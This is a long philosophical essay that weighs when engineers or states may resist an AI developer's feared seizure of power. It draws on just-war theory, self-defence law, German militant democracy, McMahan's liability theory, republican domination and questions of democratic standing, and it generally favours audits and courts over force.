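Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, proposed a standard between imminence and mere fear in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought a state may strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", which has to pass three tests:

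- The other side has shown a manifest intent to injure.
- It has prepared actively enough to make that intent a real danger.
- Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer's main example is the war of 1967. Egypt had moved its army towards Israel, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and its president had said that the goal of a war would be to destroy Israel. Israel attacked first and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Walzer considered this justified even though he believed that Egypt's president would have been delighted to get his way without fighting. The first test requires open hostility but not proof of a plan to attack on a particular day. But Walzer rejected the view that a neighbour's growing power alone is a reason for war. States grow stronger for many reasons, and a state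 that has threatened nobody still has a claim to be left alone.

The last-window standard depends on when the last chance for a useful defence will pass rather than when the harm will occur. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyberwar by legal experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia brought together, sets out a version. Most of the experts thought a state may act against an attacker that is clearly committed to an armed attack if it would otherwise lose its chance to defend itself effectively. That chance might come just before the attack or long before it. The reasoning suits cyberwar because a successful attack may give no warning and may disable the systems the victim would use to respond.

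Israel made a similar argument in 1981, when it bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building at Osirak. Any Iraqi bomb was still years away, but Israel said that the reactor would soon be running and that bombing it then could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, so governments were unwilling to accept that a vanishing chance to act was enough on its own to justify an attack.

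People who invoke the last window easily forget the other condition in the experts' version, that the attacker must be *clearly committed* to the attack. Without that condition, anyone about to become too strong to stop would be a lawful target, whatever she planned to do with her strength. In the timing model, a one-in-five chance of an attempted takeover could be enough to favour acting early. But a leader who would probably never attempt a takeover is not clearly committed to one. Acting early can therefore have the better expected outcome in the model while the experts' standard still forbids force.

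### What happens if everyone may strike early

In "Preventive War" (2004), the American philosopher of law David Luban accepts that a particular preventive war might do more good than harm. But he objects to a general licence for such wars, because any rule that lets one state strike early lets the others do so too. A UN panel on threats to international security made the same point that year, writing that "allowing one to so act is to allow all." Two rivals who are both arming could each lawfully attack the other, and because each would know this, both would have a further reason to attack first.

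Luban also worries about mistakes. A state that acts years in advance has to predict what another state will want and be able to do, usually from poor evidence, and it is judging its own case. Even fairly good judges would make many errors if dangerous actors were rare. Suppose ten leading AI projects have one leader each, and one of the ten means to seize power. Observers recognise a dangerous leader 80 percent of the time, but mistake a harmless one for dangerous 20 percent of the time. If they attack whenever they see danger, they will on average attack 0.8 dangerous leaders and 1.8 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of the leaders they attack would be harmless.

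Luban generally opposes preventive war but makes a narrow exception for rogue states, which have a violent record and a militaristic ideology and are building up the means to act on it. He suggests that imminence matters partly because an imminent attack is almost certain to happen, so a distant attack that was just as probable might justify the same response. The project leader has no violent record, so the exception doesn't cover her.

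One reply to the strict view is that imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary. Richard Rosen, a legal scholar who wrote about women who kill abusive partners, argued in 1993 that the law requires an imminent attack because force is usually unnecessary before then. A person with time to spare can generally run away or call the police. When he can do neither, as in the kidnapper's cellar, imminence is no longer a good test of necessity, and the law should consider necessity directly. If the engineers have no other way to stop a takeover, and never will have one, it would be arbitrary to forbid them to resist because the takeover is not yet imminent.

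Kimberly Ferzan, another legal scholar, disagreed in "Defending Imminence" (2004). She argues that self-defence is a response to aggression, and that imminence marks the point at which the other person has done something aggressive. On her account, someone who will attack next year but has not yet decided to is not an aggressor, however certain the forecast. Whether such a person can ever be a proper target is a question of liability. Her argument shows that imminence could stand for something other than necessity.

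Rosen seems to be right about the captive. But his reply helps the engineers less than it appears to, because necessity is much harder to judge than imminence. Bystanders can often see a man raising a knife. To judge force necessary against the project leader, they would have to know that she will attempt a takeover, that it would succeed, and that no regulator, court or rival could stop her in time. These are the kinds of predictions that Luban thinks people get wrong. Dropping the imminence requirement makes sense where there is other strong evidence that force is necessary, such as the kidnapper's own announcement.

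### How democracies act before a takeover

Within a country, the government can often act early without anyone taking up arms. Karl Loewenstein, a German political scientist who fled the Nazis, argued for early action in "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights" (1937). Fascists had used free speech, elections and parliamentary seats to destroy the systems that gave them these things. Loewenstein thought democracies had to become militant, for example by banning private armies and political uniforms and dissolving parties that aimed to abolish democracy, even if this meant restricting rights that democrats value.

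West Germany wrote the idea into its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Article 21 lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In the Communist case it held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

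The court changed its position in January 2017, when it refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). It ruled that a party can be banned only if it has some potential to achieve its aims, though the danger does not have to be imminent. The court found that the NPD wanted to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state based on ethnic descent, and that it was working systematically towards this. But the party had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament, and the judges saw no weighty evidence that it might succeed.

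The weakness of this test is that potential can grow quickly. The Nazi party won 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928 and 37 percent in July 1932. A court that waits for signs of success may have little time left to act, and these cases are slow. The NPD proceedings took more than three years, whereas the engineers expect the project leader to be beyond control by spring.

German law partly addresses this problem by requiring less evidence for milder measures. After the NPD ruling, parliament amended the Basic Law so that the court could cut off public funding to parties directed against the democratic order without showing that they might succeed. In 2024 the court excluded the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, from state funding for six years. Wrongly cutting off a party's funding does less damage than wrongly banning it and is easier to reverse.

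The US Supreme Court has tried two approaches. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), it upheld the convictions of eleven Communist leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The court weighed the gravity of the evil against its improbability, and Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". Under this test, even a tiny probability will justify almost anything if the feared evil is large enough. The American Communist Party was small and full of informants, and it is hard to believe that it could have overthrown the government. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) set a far stricter test, under which the government may now punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to do so.

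The German tests are hard to apply to AI because the NPD had hostile aims but little capacity to carry them out, while the project leader will soon have enormous capacity but no one can show that her aims are hostile. A rule that requires both hostile aims and capacity would not restrict her, and a rule that requires only capacity would cover every successful frontier company. The broader rule might still be acceptable if it only required audits or human guards, which harmless companies could tolerate.

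Article 20(4) of Germany's Basic Law, added in 1968 along with emergency powers for the government, gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who seeks to abolish the constitutional order "if no other remedy is available". The wording covers an attempt as well as a finished coup. But the right does not apply while the courts can still stop the attempt, because they are another remedy.

Article 20(4) is useful only if people can still resist effectively for some time after the courts fail. Germans had that time in March 1920, when troops supporting Wolfgang Kapp took Berlin and the government fled. Workers called a general strike, officials refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. AI could remove that time. If the same machines that let a leader ignore a judge also replace the strikers and the officials, the right to resist might take effect only when resistance can no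 longer work. Locke makes a very similar complaint in section 220.

### The standards at each stage

Suppose the project leader runs a company and passes through all four stages on the way to a takeover. By the second stage, she has shut out the auditors, replaced most of her staff and supplied the army with robots that will soon obey her, but she has broken no law. In the third, a court orders her to give up control of the robots, but she refuses and uses them to surround the parliament.

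The table shows whether private citizens could use force against her. The *Caroline* formula, Walzer's tests and the last-window standard concern states, so the table applies them to citizens by analogy. Courts impose party bans, so that row instead shows when a court could take a comparable step against her company.

| Standard | Ordinary lead | Growing independence | Attempted seizure | Completed takeover |
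|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | No | No | To save one's own life, or on government orders | To save one's own life |
| Kant | No | No | On government orders | No |
| Locke | No | Only after a train of abuses | Yes | Yes |
| *Caroline* formula | No | No | Yes, against an armed attack | Only against a new attack |
| Model Penal Code | No | No | Yes, against unlawful force | Only against new force |
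| Walzer's tests | No | Only if she shows hostile intent | Yes | Only against a new threat |
| Last window, attacker clearly committed | No | Only if she is committed | Yes | No window left |
| Last window alone | Possibly | Yes | Yes | No window left |
| German party ban | No | Only if her aims are hostile | Yes, if the court can still act | No court left |
| Article 20(4) | No | No, while courts can help | Yes, if nothing else can | Yes, on paper |

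Almost every standard would rule out force against her during the first stage. The exception is the last-window standard without a commitment requirement, which could permit an attack on an ordinary company if the company's opponents thought they would never get another chance. That is a good reason to reject it as a rule for when force is allowed.

The third stage seems easy to judge because she has surrounded a parliament, but with secret loyalties she might have taken power without force. The *Caroline* formula and the Model Penal Code fit that second case poorly because both concern responses to force. Locke's standard fits it better, since he counted corrupting the representatives as an attack on the constitution even without soldiers.

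Locke would still let people resist after a completed takeover, but the self-defence standards would allow it only if the ruler threatened new violence. A ruler who keeps her subjects comfortable and harmless might never need to make such a threat. The disagreement matters little in practice, because a takeover is complete, by definition, only when resistance would fail.

The choice of test matters most in the second stage, when force might still work but the evidence is poor. Given what the engineers know, they may attack her only under the version of the last-window test that doesn't require her to be committed. If one of them found training data that teaches the army's robots to obey her over the government, it would show that she has a hidden plan and has begun to carry it out. Locke would count this as an abuse, though perhaps not yet as a train of abuses. Her intent would be clear enough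 for Walzer's first test, and the *Tallinn Manual* might well treat her as committed. The *Caroline* formula would still forbid an attack, because nothing would be about to happen that day. But the engineer could also take the data to a judge that afternoon, and while a judge could still stop her, Locke, Walzer and the German constitution would all require the engineers to try that first.

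## Who may be harmed, how much, and at what odds

The timing model adds up the harm resistance causes, regardless of who suffers it. Ten units of harm to a plotter count the same as ten units to the person who cleans her office, though most people would think the difference matters enormously. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan made a similar complaint in his *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*. Doyle, a political scientist, had proposed judging preventive wars partly by how lethal and how likely the threat is. McMahan agreed with nearly everything Doyle said, but thought Doyle had largely overlooked a moral constraint based on whether the people attacked in such a war are responsible for the threat.

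### How people become liable before they attack

A person is liable to a harm if she has acted in a way that forfeits her right not to suffer it. Harming her then does not wrong her, as long as the harm is needed to avert a threat and is not excessive. Unlike deserving punishment, liability ends once harming her would no longer help anybody, however badly she has behaved.

Someone who is not liable keeps her rights. Others may still be justified in harming her as the lesser evil, but they wrong her and owe her compensation. As McMahan explains in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, this justification is much harder to meet than one based on liability. A defender may kill several liable attackers to save one victim. If his defence would kill bystanders as a side effect, he must save more people than he kills, and if he uses their deaths as a means, he must save many more.

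Liability comes from what people have done, so it is hard to see how someone who has not yet attacked anyone could be liable to preventive harm. McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) considers two imaginary cases. In the Paralysis Case, an illness will leave a patient unable to move in about a week. An old enemy tells the patient he will kill him then, and the enemy's diary details the plan. The enemy has persuaded the police that the patient is delusional, and only one hospital can keep the patient alive. McMahan thinks the patient may kill his enemy now. In the Future Killer Case, a five-year-old boy has a rare combination of genes that makes him more than 99 percent likely to become a serial killer. Locking him away might be permissible, but McMahan thinks it would be an injustice, and society would owe him as normal and happy a life as it could provide. The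 boy may be as dangerous as the patient's enemy, but he has done nothing that could make him lose his rights.

McMahan thinks people can make themselves liable before they attack in several ways. One is to commit an offence that leads towards the attack. He imagines a violent husband who is holding his wife captive and will leave for military service in two days. Two days of captivity would not justify killing him, but the captivity together with the threat to her life could. Filing a false tax return would not add to his liability, because it has nothing to do with the danger to her. People can also become liable by planning an attack, as the man with the diary did, or merely by deciding to carry one out. In the later essay, McMahan argues that even seriously considering a murder could be enough. If someone's deliberations raise an innocent person's risk of being murdered from almost nothing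 to 10 percent, and nobody will be able to intervene later, he sees no reason why the innocent person should bear the risk.

McMahan admits that this last argument has no practical use, because nobody can observe a bare intention and there is usually some way to prevent a murder other than killing the potential murderer early. He writes that an infallible "intentionometer" would profoundly change the ethics of prevention.

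### Four possible targets

Suppose an engineer does find the training data that makes the army's robots loyal to the project leader, along with messages in which the leader sets a date for the takeover. The leader is then in much the same position as the man with the diary, and is liable to whatever harm is necessary and proportionate to stop her. McMahan warns that a plan is weaker evidence of what a state will do than of what a person will do, because a government contains many people with conflicting aims who may obstruct one another. But if AI systems carry out one leader's orders, few people can obstruct her, and her written plan may predict the project's behaviour unusually well.

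A leader might also have done other things wrong, but McMahan counts only wrongs connected to the threat. The engineers could not attack her for dodging taxes, though lying to auditors about the robots would count. The philosopher Thomas Hurka replied in *Liability and Just Cause* (2007) that McMahan interprets this requirement very strictly. A looser rule would make it easy to find some offence that justifies attacking a feared person, which seems a good reason to keep the strict one here.

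The developer who leads the race but has no plan to seize power is harder to judge. Unlike the boy, she chose to do something dangerous. McMahan describes a careful driver who loses control of her well-maintained car in a freak event and heads towards a pedestrian. He thinks the pedestrian may kill her if he must, because she chose to drive knowing that it carried a small risk of killing someone, though he grants that not everybody agrees. The developer took a larger and more predictable risk than the driver. But she would have to make a further choice before she threatened anyone, whereas the driver's car is already out of control.

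McMahan addresses this problem with the case of peacetime soldiers whose government is secretly planning an unjust war. He thinks they can be liable to attack if they chose to join the army and would fight when ordered. Soldiers who would refuse are not liable, even if nobody can tell them apart from the rest. By the same reasoning, a developer who would never use her power wrongly is not liable to attack as a future usurper. Attacking her would wrong her, even if the evidence against her looked strong.

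A developer who locked out the auditors may still have a weaker complaint about being harmed than a stranger would. McMahan suggests that people who knowingly make others reasonably afraid of them might lose the right to fight back, or that harm to them might count for somewhat less, and she has done something similar. Good intentions do not fully protect her either. McMahan argues that a soldier who enlisted for noble reasons can be liable if his government is preparing an unjust war, because his reasons excuse him from blame but do not make his choice right. In *Duty and Liability* (2012), the legal philosopher Victor Tadros considers it too restrictive to tie liability to responsibility at all, so on his view some people could be liable whom McMahan would protect.

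An ordinary employee, like a soldier who enlists, has chosen to join. In 2006 McMahan thought that merely being disposed to obey could not make soldiers liable to be attacked, since psychological experiments suggest that most people will obey an order to harm others. He found it more plausible that enlisting could. His later essay defends that view and extends it to repression at home. He imagines learning one evening that a Syrian army unit will be ordered the next morning to attack neighbourhoods in Hama. He thinks the soldiers who would obey are liable to be attacked during the night.

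Employees of an AI company are much less likely to be liable to violence than the soldiers in Hama, who would do the killing themselves. An engineer may have finished training the model months ago. If so, injuring her does nothing to stop it, and she is not liable to injury even if she shares the blame. Engineers whose continued work is essential to the plot have a weaker claim to be left alone, especially if they know about the plot. But if they know little and would leave if they knew more, telling them is kinder and more useful than hurting them. A court could reasonably lock the whole staff out of the building for a week, because nobody has a strong right to enter a particular laboratory.

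Bystanders are not liable to be harmed. Suppose a hospital uses the company's AI to read scans, and patients die because saboteurs have shut down the servers. The hospital's fees helped pay for the project, but that contribution is far too small for the patients to lose their right not to be harmed. The saboteurs would need a lesser-evil justification, and it would have to be even stronger if they had hoped the deaths would turn the public against the company.

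### Is it wrong to build power that nobody can check?

The developer's liability has so far depended on what she would do with her power. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, think someone can wrong people by holding power over them, even without using it. Philip Pettit, in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), says one agent dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices more or less at will. His example is an employer who could fire people for speaking about politics but lets them say what they like, so that they speak only with his permission.

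Republican philosophers say much the same about a slave with a kind owner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), many of them think that only outside checks, not self-restraint by the powerful, can reduce domination at all. By that reasoning, neither a promise by the project leader nor an ethics board she could dismiss would help. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies to AI the republican idea that people are free only when they have some power in return over those who govern them.

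If the argument from domination is right, the engineers no longer need to forecast what the leader will do. They only have to show that by spring nobody will be able to stop her, and they might be 90 percent sure of that. But the loss is smaller, because living at the mercy of a ruler who leaves people alone is better than living under a cruel one. If they put that loss at 20 instead of 100, the expected loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18, about the same as the 20 they got from a one-in-five chance of a loss of 100, so the argument doesn't make their case much stronger.

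The argument also has a timing problem. A developer who is still building an uncheckable capability can be sued and shut down, so she does not yet dominate the people who will later be at her mercy. Pettit adds that an agent can dominate others only if it knows about its power. The most defensible version of the argument is probably that she does wrong if she knows where her project is heading and refuses the outside checks that would prevent it. Her good intentions are a poor excuse for refusing, since auditors would not stop her from curing diseases. She might reply that checks would let a less scrupulous rival overtake her. That risk could justify keeping secrets from the rival, but not from a court.

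Critics say that the republican view condemns too many people, since large men can overpower small ones and persuasive people can talk the gullible out of their savings. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination". Applied to technology, the republican view suggests that anyone who invents something valuable thereby becomes a legitimate target. Kant described a similar danger in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he remarked that when a state accumulates treasure, others may see it as preparation for war and feel compelled to attack first.

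Pettit can answer most of this. He limits the serious complaint to basic liberties, such as speaking, moving home and managing one's own affairs. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which they can do without being equally rich or strong. Law and social norms often restrain the powerful well enough. A company with the best battery in the world doesn't make its owner anyone's master, because it can still lose a lawsuit, pay a fine and face a strike. A company that supplied the army's robots, the judges' advisers and the only systems able to inspect either of them would be harder to restrain in these ways.

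Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, objects to subordination, or standing beneath another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit describes this view, having less power or status than someone else can be enough, which brings it closer to treating one person's success as an injury to others. But people's actions or feelings must also reflect an awareness of the difference, and only individuals can be superiors. Kolodny's account would therefore have trouble condemning a secret takeover, or one in which a company ruled rather than any individual, and Pettit's account fits those cases better.

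Even if building such power is wrong, it does not follow that anyone may use force against the developer. Many employers have more power over their staff than Pettit thinks they should, yet nobody concludes that the staff may burn down the office. The natural remedy for unchecked power is to impose checks on it. But the wrong might be like the captivity in McMahan's example, which is too slight to justify serious harm on its own. It could still make the developer liable to such harm when combined with evidence of a worse threat.

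Legislation would make that wrong much easier to identify. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction in 2003, but McMahan argues that possessing them would have been a wrong of the relevant kind, partly because a ceasefire agreement forbade it. The project leader has broken no law, so there is no comparable violation to point to. If a law required outside audits of military AI systems, evading an audit would be an offence that both contributed to the danger and was evidence of it. A harmless developer could avoid liability by letting the auditors in.

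### What necessity and proportionality add

Even against a liable target, resisters must ask whether a less harmful method would work about as well. The patient in the Paralysis Case is permitted to act only because the police have failed him and he cannot hire a bodyguard or flee.

Whether an attack is necessary also depends on what the feared party could do to reassure others. Patell and Guest argue that a leading state might prevent a war by showing restraint, which would make its rivals more confident that it will not trample them. The leader inside a country could do something similar by giving a court control over her robots. Attacking her is unnecessary if she would accept such an arrangement. If she refuses one that would barely burden an honest person, her refusal is some evidence against her, although she may just be stubborn.

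Proportionality must be judged separately for different victims. McMahan thinks people with less responsibility are liable to less harm, so harm that would be acceptable for a proven plotter may be excessive for her employees. Harm to bystanders must be justified as the lesser evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on revolution points out that disabling a power grid can kill people even if nobody fires a shot. It adds that a revolution to relieve a persecuted minority could be disproportionate if it damaged everyone's security enough, even if the minority's suffering were given more weight.

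An attack meant to destroy only equipment in an empty building may still kill people. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor was legitimate, partly because it came on a Sunday, when the French engineers were away. He writes that it caused no casualties, but by most accounts it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel presumably took more care than a group of frightened engineers could, so such a group would have even less reason to assume that a building was empty.

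### Adding escalation to the model

So far c, the expected harm from resistance, has included only direct harm. But resistance can start a chain of responses in which the leader's supporters retaliate, the government declares an emergency and other groups take up arms. Suppose serious resistance has a 5 percent chance of starting a conflict that would do 200 units of harm, twice as much as the takeover itself. That adds 0.05 × 200 = 10 to c, raising it from 10 to 20.

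With the earlier figures of p = 0.2, L = 100 and s0 = 0.6, acting now has an expected loss of 20 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 28, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Acting now is therefore worse, even if waiting would remove any chance of success.

Suppose parliament considers a cheap measure, such as requiring outside auditors and human guards at the data centres. The measure costs 1 and has a 30 percent chance of stopping an attempt if parliament adopts it now, or a 20 percent chance if parliament waits. The expected loss is 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 15 if parliament acts now and 0.2 × (1 + 0.8 × 100) = 16.2 if it waits. Both are better than doing nothing.

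The table is based on the assumption that serious action has no chance of working later. Under that assumption, waiting to resist is more harmful than doing nothing, because people who wait suffer the harms of resisting when resistance can no longer succeed.

| Option | Cost (c) | Act now | Wait | Do nothing | Acting now is best if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious action, no escalation | 10 | 18 | 22 | 20 | 17% |
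| Serious action, 5% chance of conflict | 20 | 28 | 24 | 20 | 33% |
| Cheap measure | 1 | 15 | 16.2 | 20 | 9% |

The milder measure is only half as likely to work as serious action, yet it has a lower expected loss even without escalation. Moving from the milder measure to serious action would prevent another 6 units of expected loss but add at least 9. So a more effective method can pass the necessity test and still be disproportionate.

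A small chance of escalation is enough to change whether serious action is worthwhile. As before, serious action stops being worthwhile when its total expected harm reaches 12, and direct harm already accounts for 10. Escalation can therefore add no more than 2, which corresponds to a 1 percent chance of civil conflict. The engineers could hardly tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance, so they should be very wary of a plan that depends on the difference.

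The risk also varies widely with the setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on revolution criticizes philosophers for often assuming, without much evidence, that overthrowing a government leads to violent anarchy, or that it doesn't. It recommends judging the risk case by case. The possible harm is far greater between nuclear powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. But it adds that they might not, because policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction.

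Open threats can make escalation more likely. *International Right and Pre-Emptive Action* (2009), a commentary on Kant, discusses his example of small states that fear a powerful neighbour, though it has not yet injured them. Kant thought they could not openly adopt a policy of acting first, because the neighbour would hear of it and strike before they were ready. Elsewhere he was more permissive, claiming that a state's frightening growth can justify an attack on it. A group that announced it would attack any AI project close to gaining power no one could check would likewise give the leading project a reason to hurry.

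Mild, reversible measures such as audits have other advantages not reflected in the numbers. If the leader proves harmless, parliament can end the audits and compensate her for the delay, much as society would owe something to the boy in the Future Killer Case. Audits also take away nothing that she has a strong right to keep, so parliament need not show that she is liable to serious harm before requiring them. Restaurants likewise accept kitchen inspections without being accused of serving unsafe food. Audits may also reveal whether stronger action is needed, whereas an early attack may destroy the evidence.

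These measures can still go wrong. Inspectors may abuse their access, a temporary rule may become permanent, and a leader who dislikes audits may move faster to escape them. But these risks would have to be very large to make a mild measure as dangerous as force.

### When the loss is said to be almost unlimited

Some people would object that 100 is much too small a value for L, because a permanent takeover could affect everyone who will ever live, perhaps trillions of people. But with a large enough L, the model will justify almost anything, which is the same flaw as in the Supreme Court's test in *Dennis*.

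Suppose L is a trillion lives, the chance of a takeover attempt is one in a million, and killing some people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping it. The expected benefit is a trillion divided by a million and then by a thousand, which is 1,000 lives. Under the model, killing up to 999 people would then be justified. Evidence that the leader was trustworthy would hardly help her, because no evidence could reduce the probability of a takeover attempt to exactly zero. She could use the same reasoning to justify seizing power, since there is always some tiny chance that a rival will otherwise do something even worse.

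Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) illustrates the general problem. An unarmed mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward for handing over his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger keeps increasing the reward until the expected value favours handing it over, and Pascal does.

Rights-based writers can resist this by refusing to weigh rights in the calculation. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit what people may do to one another, even for a good end. On McMahan's account, too, a one-in-a-million chance that the leader will attempt a takeover cannot make her liable, because it is not something she has done, and increasing L does not change that.

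This blocks part of the argument, but the lesser-evil justification remains. McMahan writes that a preventive war against people who are not liable would have to avert a nearly apocalyptic harm, even after a discount for uncertainty. People who fear an AI takeover say it would be such a harm. Nozick himself left open whether rights hold when the alternative is catastrophe. If rights can be overridden above some finite threshold of harm, a large enough possible harm will always exceed it. Rights-based writers therefore need a further condition, such as a minimum standard of evidence that applies however large the harm would be. Any precise minimum would be somewhat arbitrary, but courts use "beyond reasonable doubt" despite the same difficulty.

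Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have tried other solutions. Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Hayden Wilkinson defended the opposite view in 2022, because rules that ignore small probabilities have strange implications of their own. Another approach, which Luban applies to preventive war, is to judge the policy instead of the single act. A general licence to kill over a one-in-a-million fear of takeover would lead to many killings and prevent very few takeovers. McMahan makes a related point about the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq. The administration cited weapons of mass destruction, recent aggressive wars and hostile rhetoric, but critics observed that all three also applied to the United States.

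Perhaps the best consequentialist reply is that an enormous L also makes the possible harms of an attack enormous. If harm to future generations is a reason to attack the leader, it is also a reason not to risk a war that could end civilisation, or a failed attack that gives her an excuse to seize emergency powers. When the probabilities are tiny, nobody can tell whether an attack makes the catastrophe more or less likely. Large stakes then give people a reason to look for better evidence and to prefer actions that are very unlikely to backfire.

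### Could concentrated power be the lesser evil?

Some people think the engineers may be trying to prevent the wrong disaster. Bostrom suggested in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) that some future technology might let small groups cause mass destruction so easily that civilisation could survive only with extraordinary surveillance and policing. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post whose author wanted criticism, applies this worry to AI.

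The post argues that the cost of training an advanced AI system falls quickly, so many people may eventually be able to use one to design cheap and highly destructive weapons. Defence would not keep up, because defenders must cover every weakness and an attacker needs only one. For example, an enemy could get around expensive missile interceptors by putting a bomb in a shipping container. Threats of retaliation work between two powers but become unreliable as more powers are involved. The author therefore expects that somebody, probably the United States and China together, will have to monopolise the most dangerous AI before it spreads.

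The author also thinks that life under such a monopoly might be tolerable. AI could make goods so abundant that a ruler who cared even slightly about helping people could give everyone a very good life with little sacrifice. Harsher rulers could not easily remove her if she had her own weapons, just as the United States cannot easily impose its wishes on North Korea.

A commenter replied that people also enjoy having power over others, and that for many this urge is stronger than kindness. The commenter argued that ordinary people gained political influence when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, because rulers then had to fear the people they ruled. Economic value alone had not protected ordinary people, since even a slave can dig up diamonds. The commenter also considered North Korea a poor example, because its government can threaten foreigners but its own citizens cannot threaten it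 in a comparable way.

This reply is convincing about kindness but goes too far in welcoming cheap offensive weapons, which the commenter thinks would be good because they would keep the masses dangerous to the powerful. A weapon that frightens a dictator can also kill a city full of people who have never oppressed anyone, and the person who uses it may not care about democracy. The commenter thinks no small group could defeat an army even with such weapons, but a group could kill a city's people without defeating an army.

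A society can also keep dangerous technology in few hands without giving anyone unchecked power. Elected governments control nuclear weapons today, and their citizens can still vote them out. The post's author would answer that an authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project needs a strategic advantage over everyone else. It may need one over other countries, but it does not need to escape its own courts and voters. The post's hopeful scenario depends on several powerful people who can restrain one another, so it does not support rule by one person.

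The objection still matters for how people resist. If breaking up the leader's project raised the chance of a mass-casualty attack by 5 percentage points, and the harm from such an attack were 200, the expected harm of resistance would rise by another 10, as much as escalation added. This risk would count most heavily against leaking the model itself or scattering its technology among competitors. It would count much less against putting human guards and outside auditors inside the project, because the dangerous technology would stay where it was.

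## Who has the standing to act

A parliament can put guards and auditors in the project leader's data centres because voters elected it to make such decisions. Her engineers have no such mandate, so they would have to explain why they were the right people to harm her, even if she were liable to be harmed and harming her were necessary and proportionate. Similarly, a burglar may belong in prison, but his neighbours have no right to imprison him themselves.

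How much standing people need depends on what they do. An engineer who resigns needs nobody's permission, but someone who burns down a data centre decides for everyone who relied on it, and someone who brings down a government decides for the whole country. Some older writers therefore left rebellion to officials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez held in 1609 that only "lesser magistrates" had the authority to try to overthrow a government. Under this rule, a minister or judge might move against the leader, but an engineer could not, however good his evidence. The rule excludes lone fanatics, but it is useless if AI systems have replaced the officials or the officials are part of the plot.

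### Must a minority have the majority behind it?

Locke left it to the majority to judge whether a ruler is a tyrant. Sreenivasan's *Rights and Revolution* (2024) sets out Locke's reasoning. People who join a political society give its majority their natural power to judge and punish wrongs, and cannot take it back. A minority that recognises a tyrant must therefore put up with him until most citizens recognise him too.

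Renzo, in *Revolution and Intervention* (2020), reaches a similar conclusion from the value of self-determination, a people's right to decide together how to govern itself. He argues that a colonial power would wrong the people it ruled even if it respected all their other basic rights, and that revolutionaries can wrong people in the same way. Usually a vanguard such as the Bolsheviks starts the fighting and tries to win over the rest of the population, who had no part in the decision. Renzo thinks such a vanguard, much like a foreign army that comes to liberate the country, needs the people's consent or, if it cannot ask them, good reason to think they would give it. He doesn't say how many people must consent, but Sreenivasan takes him to mean a majority.

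McMahan and others object that a majority has no right to keep a minority oppressed by refusing to let anyone rescue it. Renzo replies that some people lose their say, including those responsible for the abuses, those who could have helped prevent them without unreasonable sacrifice, and those who oppose a rescue because they profit from the injustice. Pacifists keep their say, as do people who fear that foreign troops would destroy a valued way of life. Applied to the project leader, Renzo's rule would exclude her fellow plotters, but not the millions of voters who like her company's cheap medicines and have never heard of a plot.

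Sreenivasan rejects the majority's veto over revolt in at least some cases, because he thinks majority decisions bind people only under certain conditions. Slaves have no reason to accept what free citizens decide, and women who cannot vote need not accept the men's verdict that the government is not a tyranny. He also thinks a majority's verdict must at least be informed to have enough moral force to keep people under a real tyranny. In practice, a majority needs freedom of speech, the press and association to be adequately informed, so without these freedoms its verdict cannot block anyone's revolt.

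When one of these conditions fails, a minority has what Sreenivasan calls a liberty to revolt, which means only that its members no longer have a duty to leave the government in place. Revolt may still be wrong because it would fail or kill too many people. A single dissident could have this liberty, but only a group with a reasonable chance of winning could be permitted to use it. If the group needs foreign troops to win, the majority regains its veto, because Sreenivasan accepts that foreign states may not intervene against ordinary oppression without the majority's authorisation.

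His argument, though surely right about the slaves, assumes that the tyranny already exists and that the minority has correctly identified it. The engineers can't assume either. They disagree with their fellow citizens about a forecast, in a country where everyone can vote and newspapers can print what they like. If the leader runs a company, the engineers' case is even harder to make, because they would be using force that a legitimate government had decided not to use.

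### Consent from people who do not see the danger

Voters can have all these freedoms and still not know what is happening. For example, newspapers cannot report on training data that nobody outside the project has seen. Sreenivasan defends a free press because it keeps the majority informed, so his reasoning suggests that a majority deceived about a crucial fact could not bind people who know the truth. If voters rely on the leader's own AI systems to follow the news, such deception might become common even where the press is legally free.

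However, nearly every minority that claims to act for the public believes the public has been deceived. If that belief were enough to override the majority, a minority could ignore the majority whenever they disagreed. There has to be evidence of deception besides the disagreement itself. Evidence that the leader hid a particular document or gave auditors false answers would count, because an outsider could check it.

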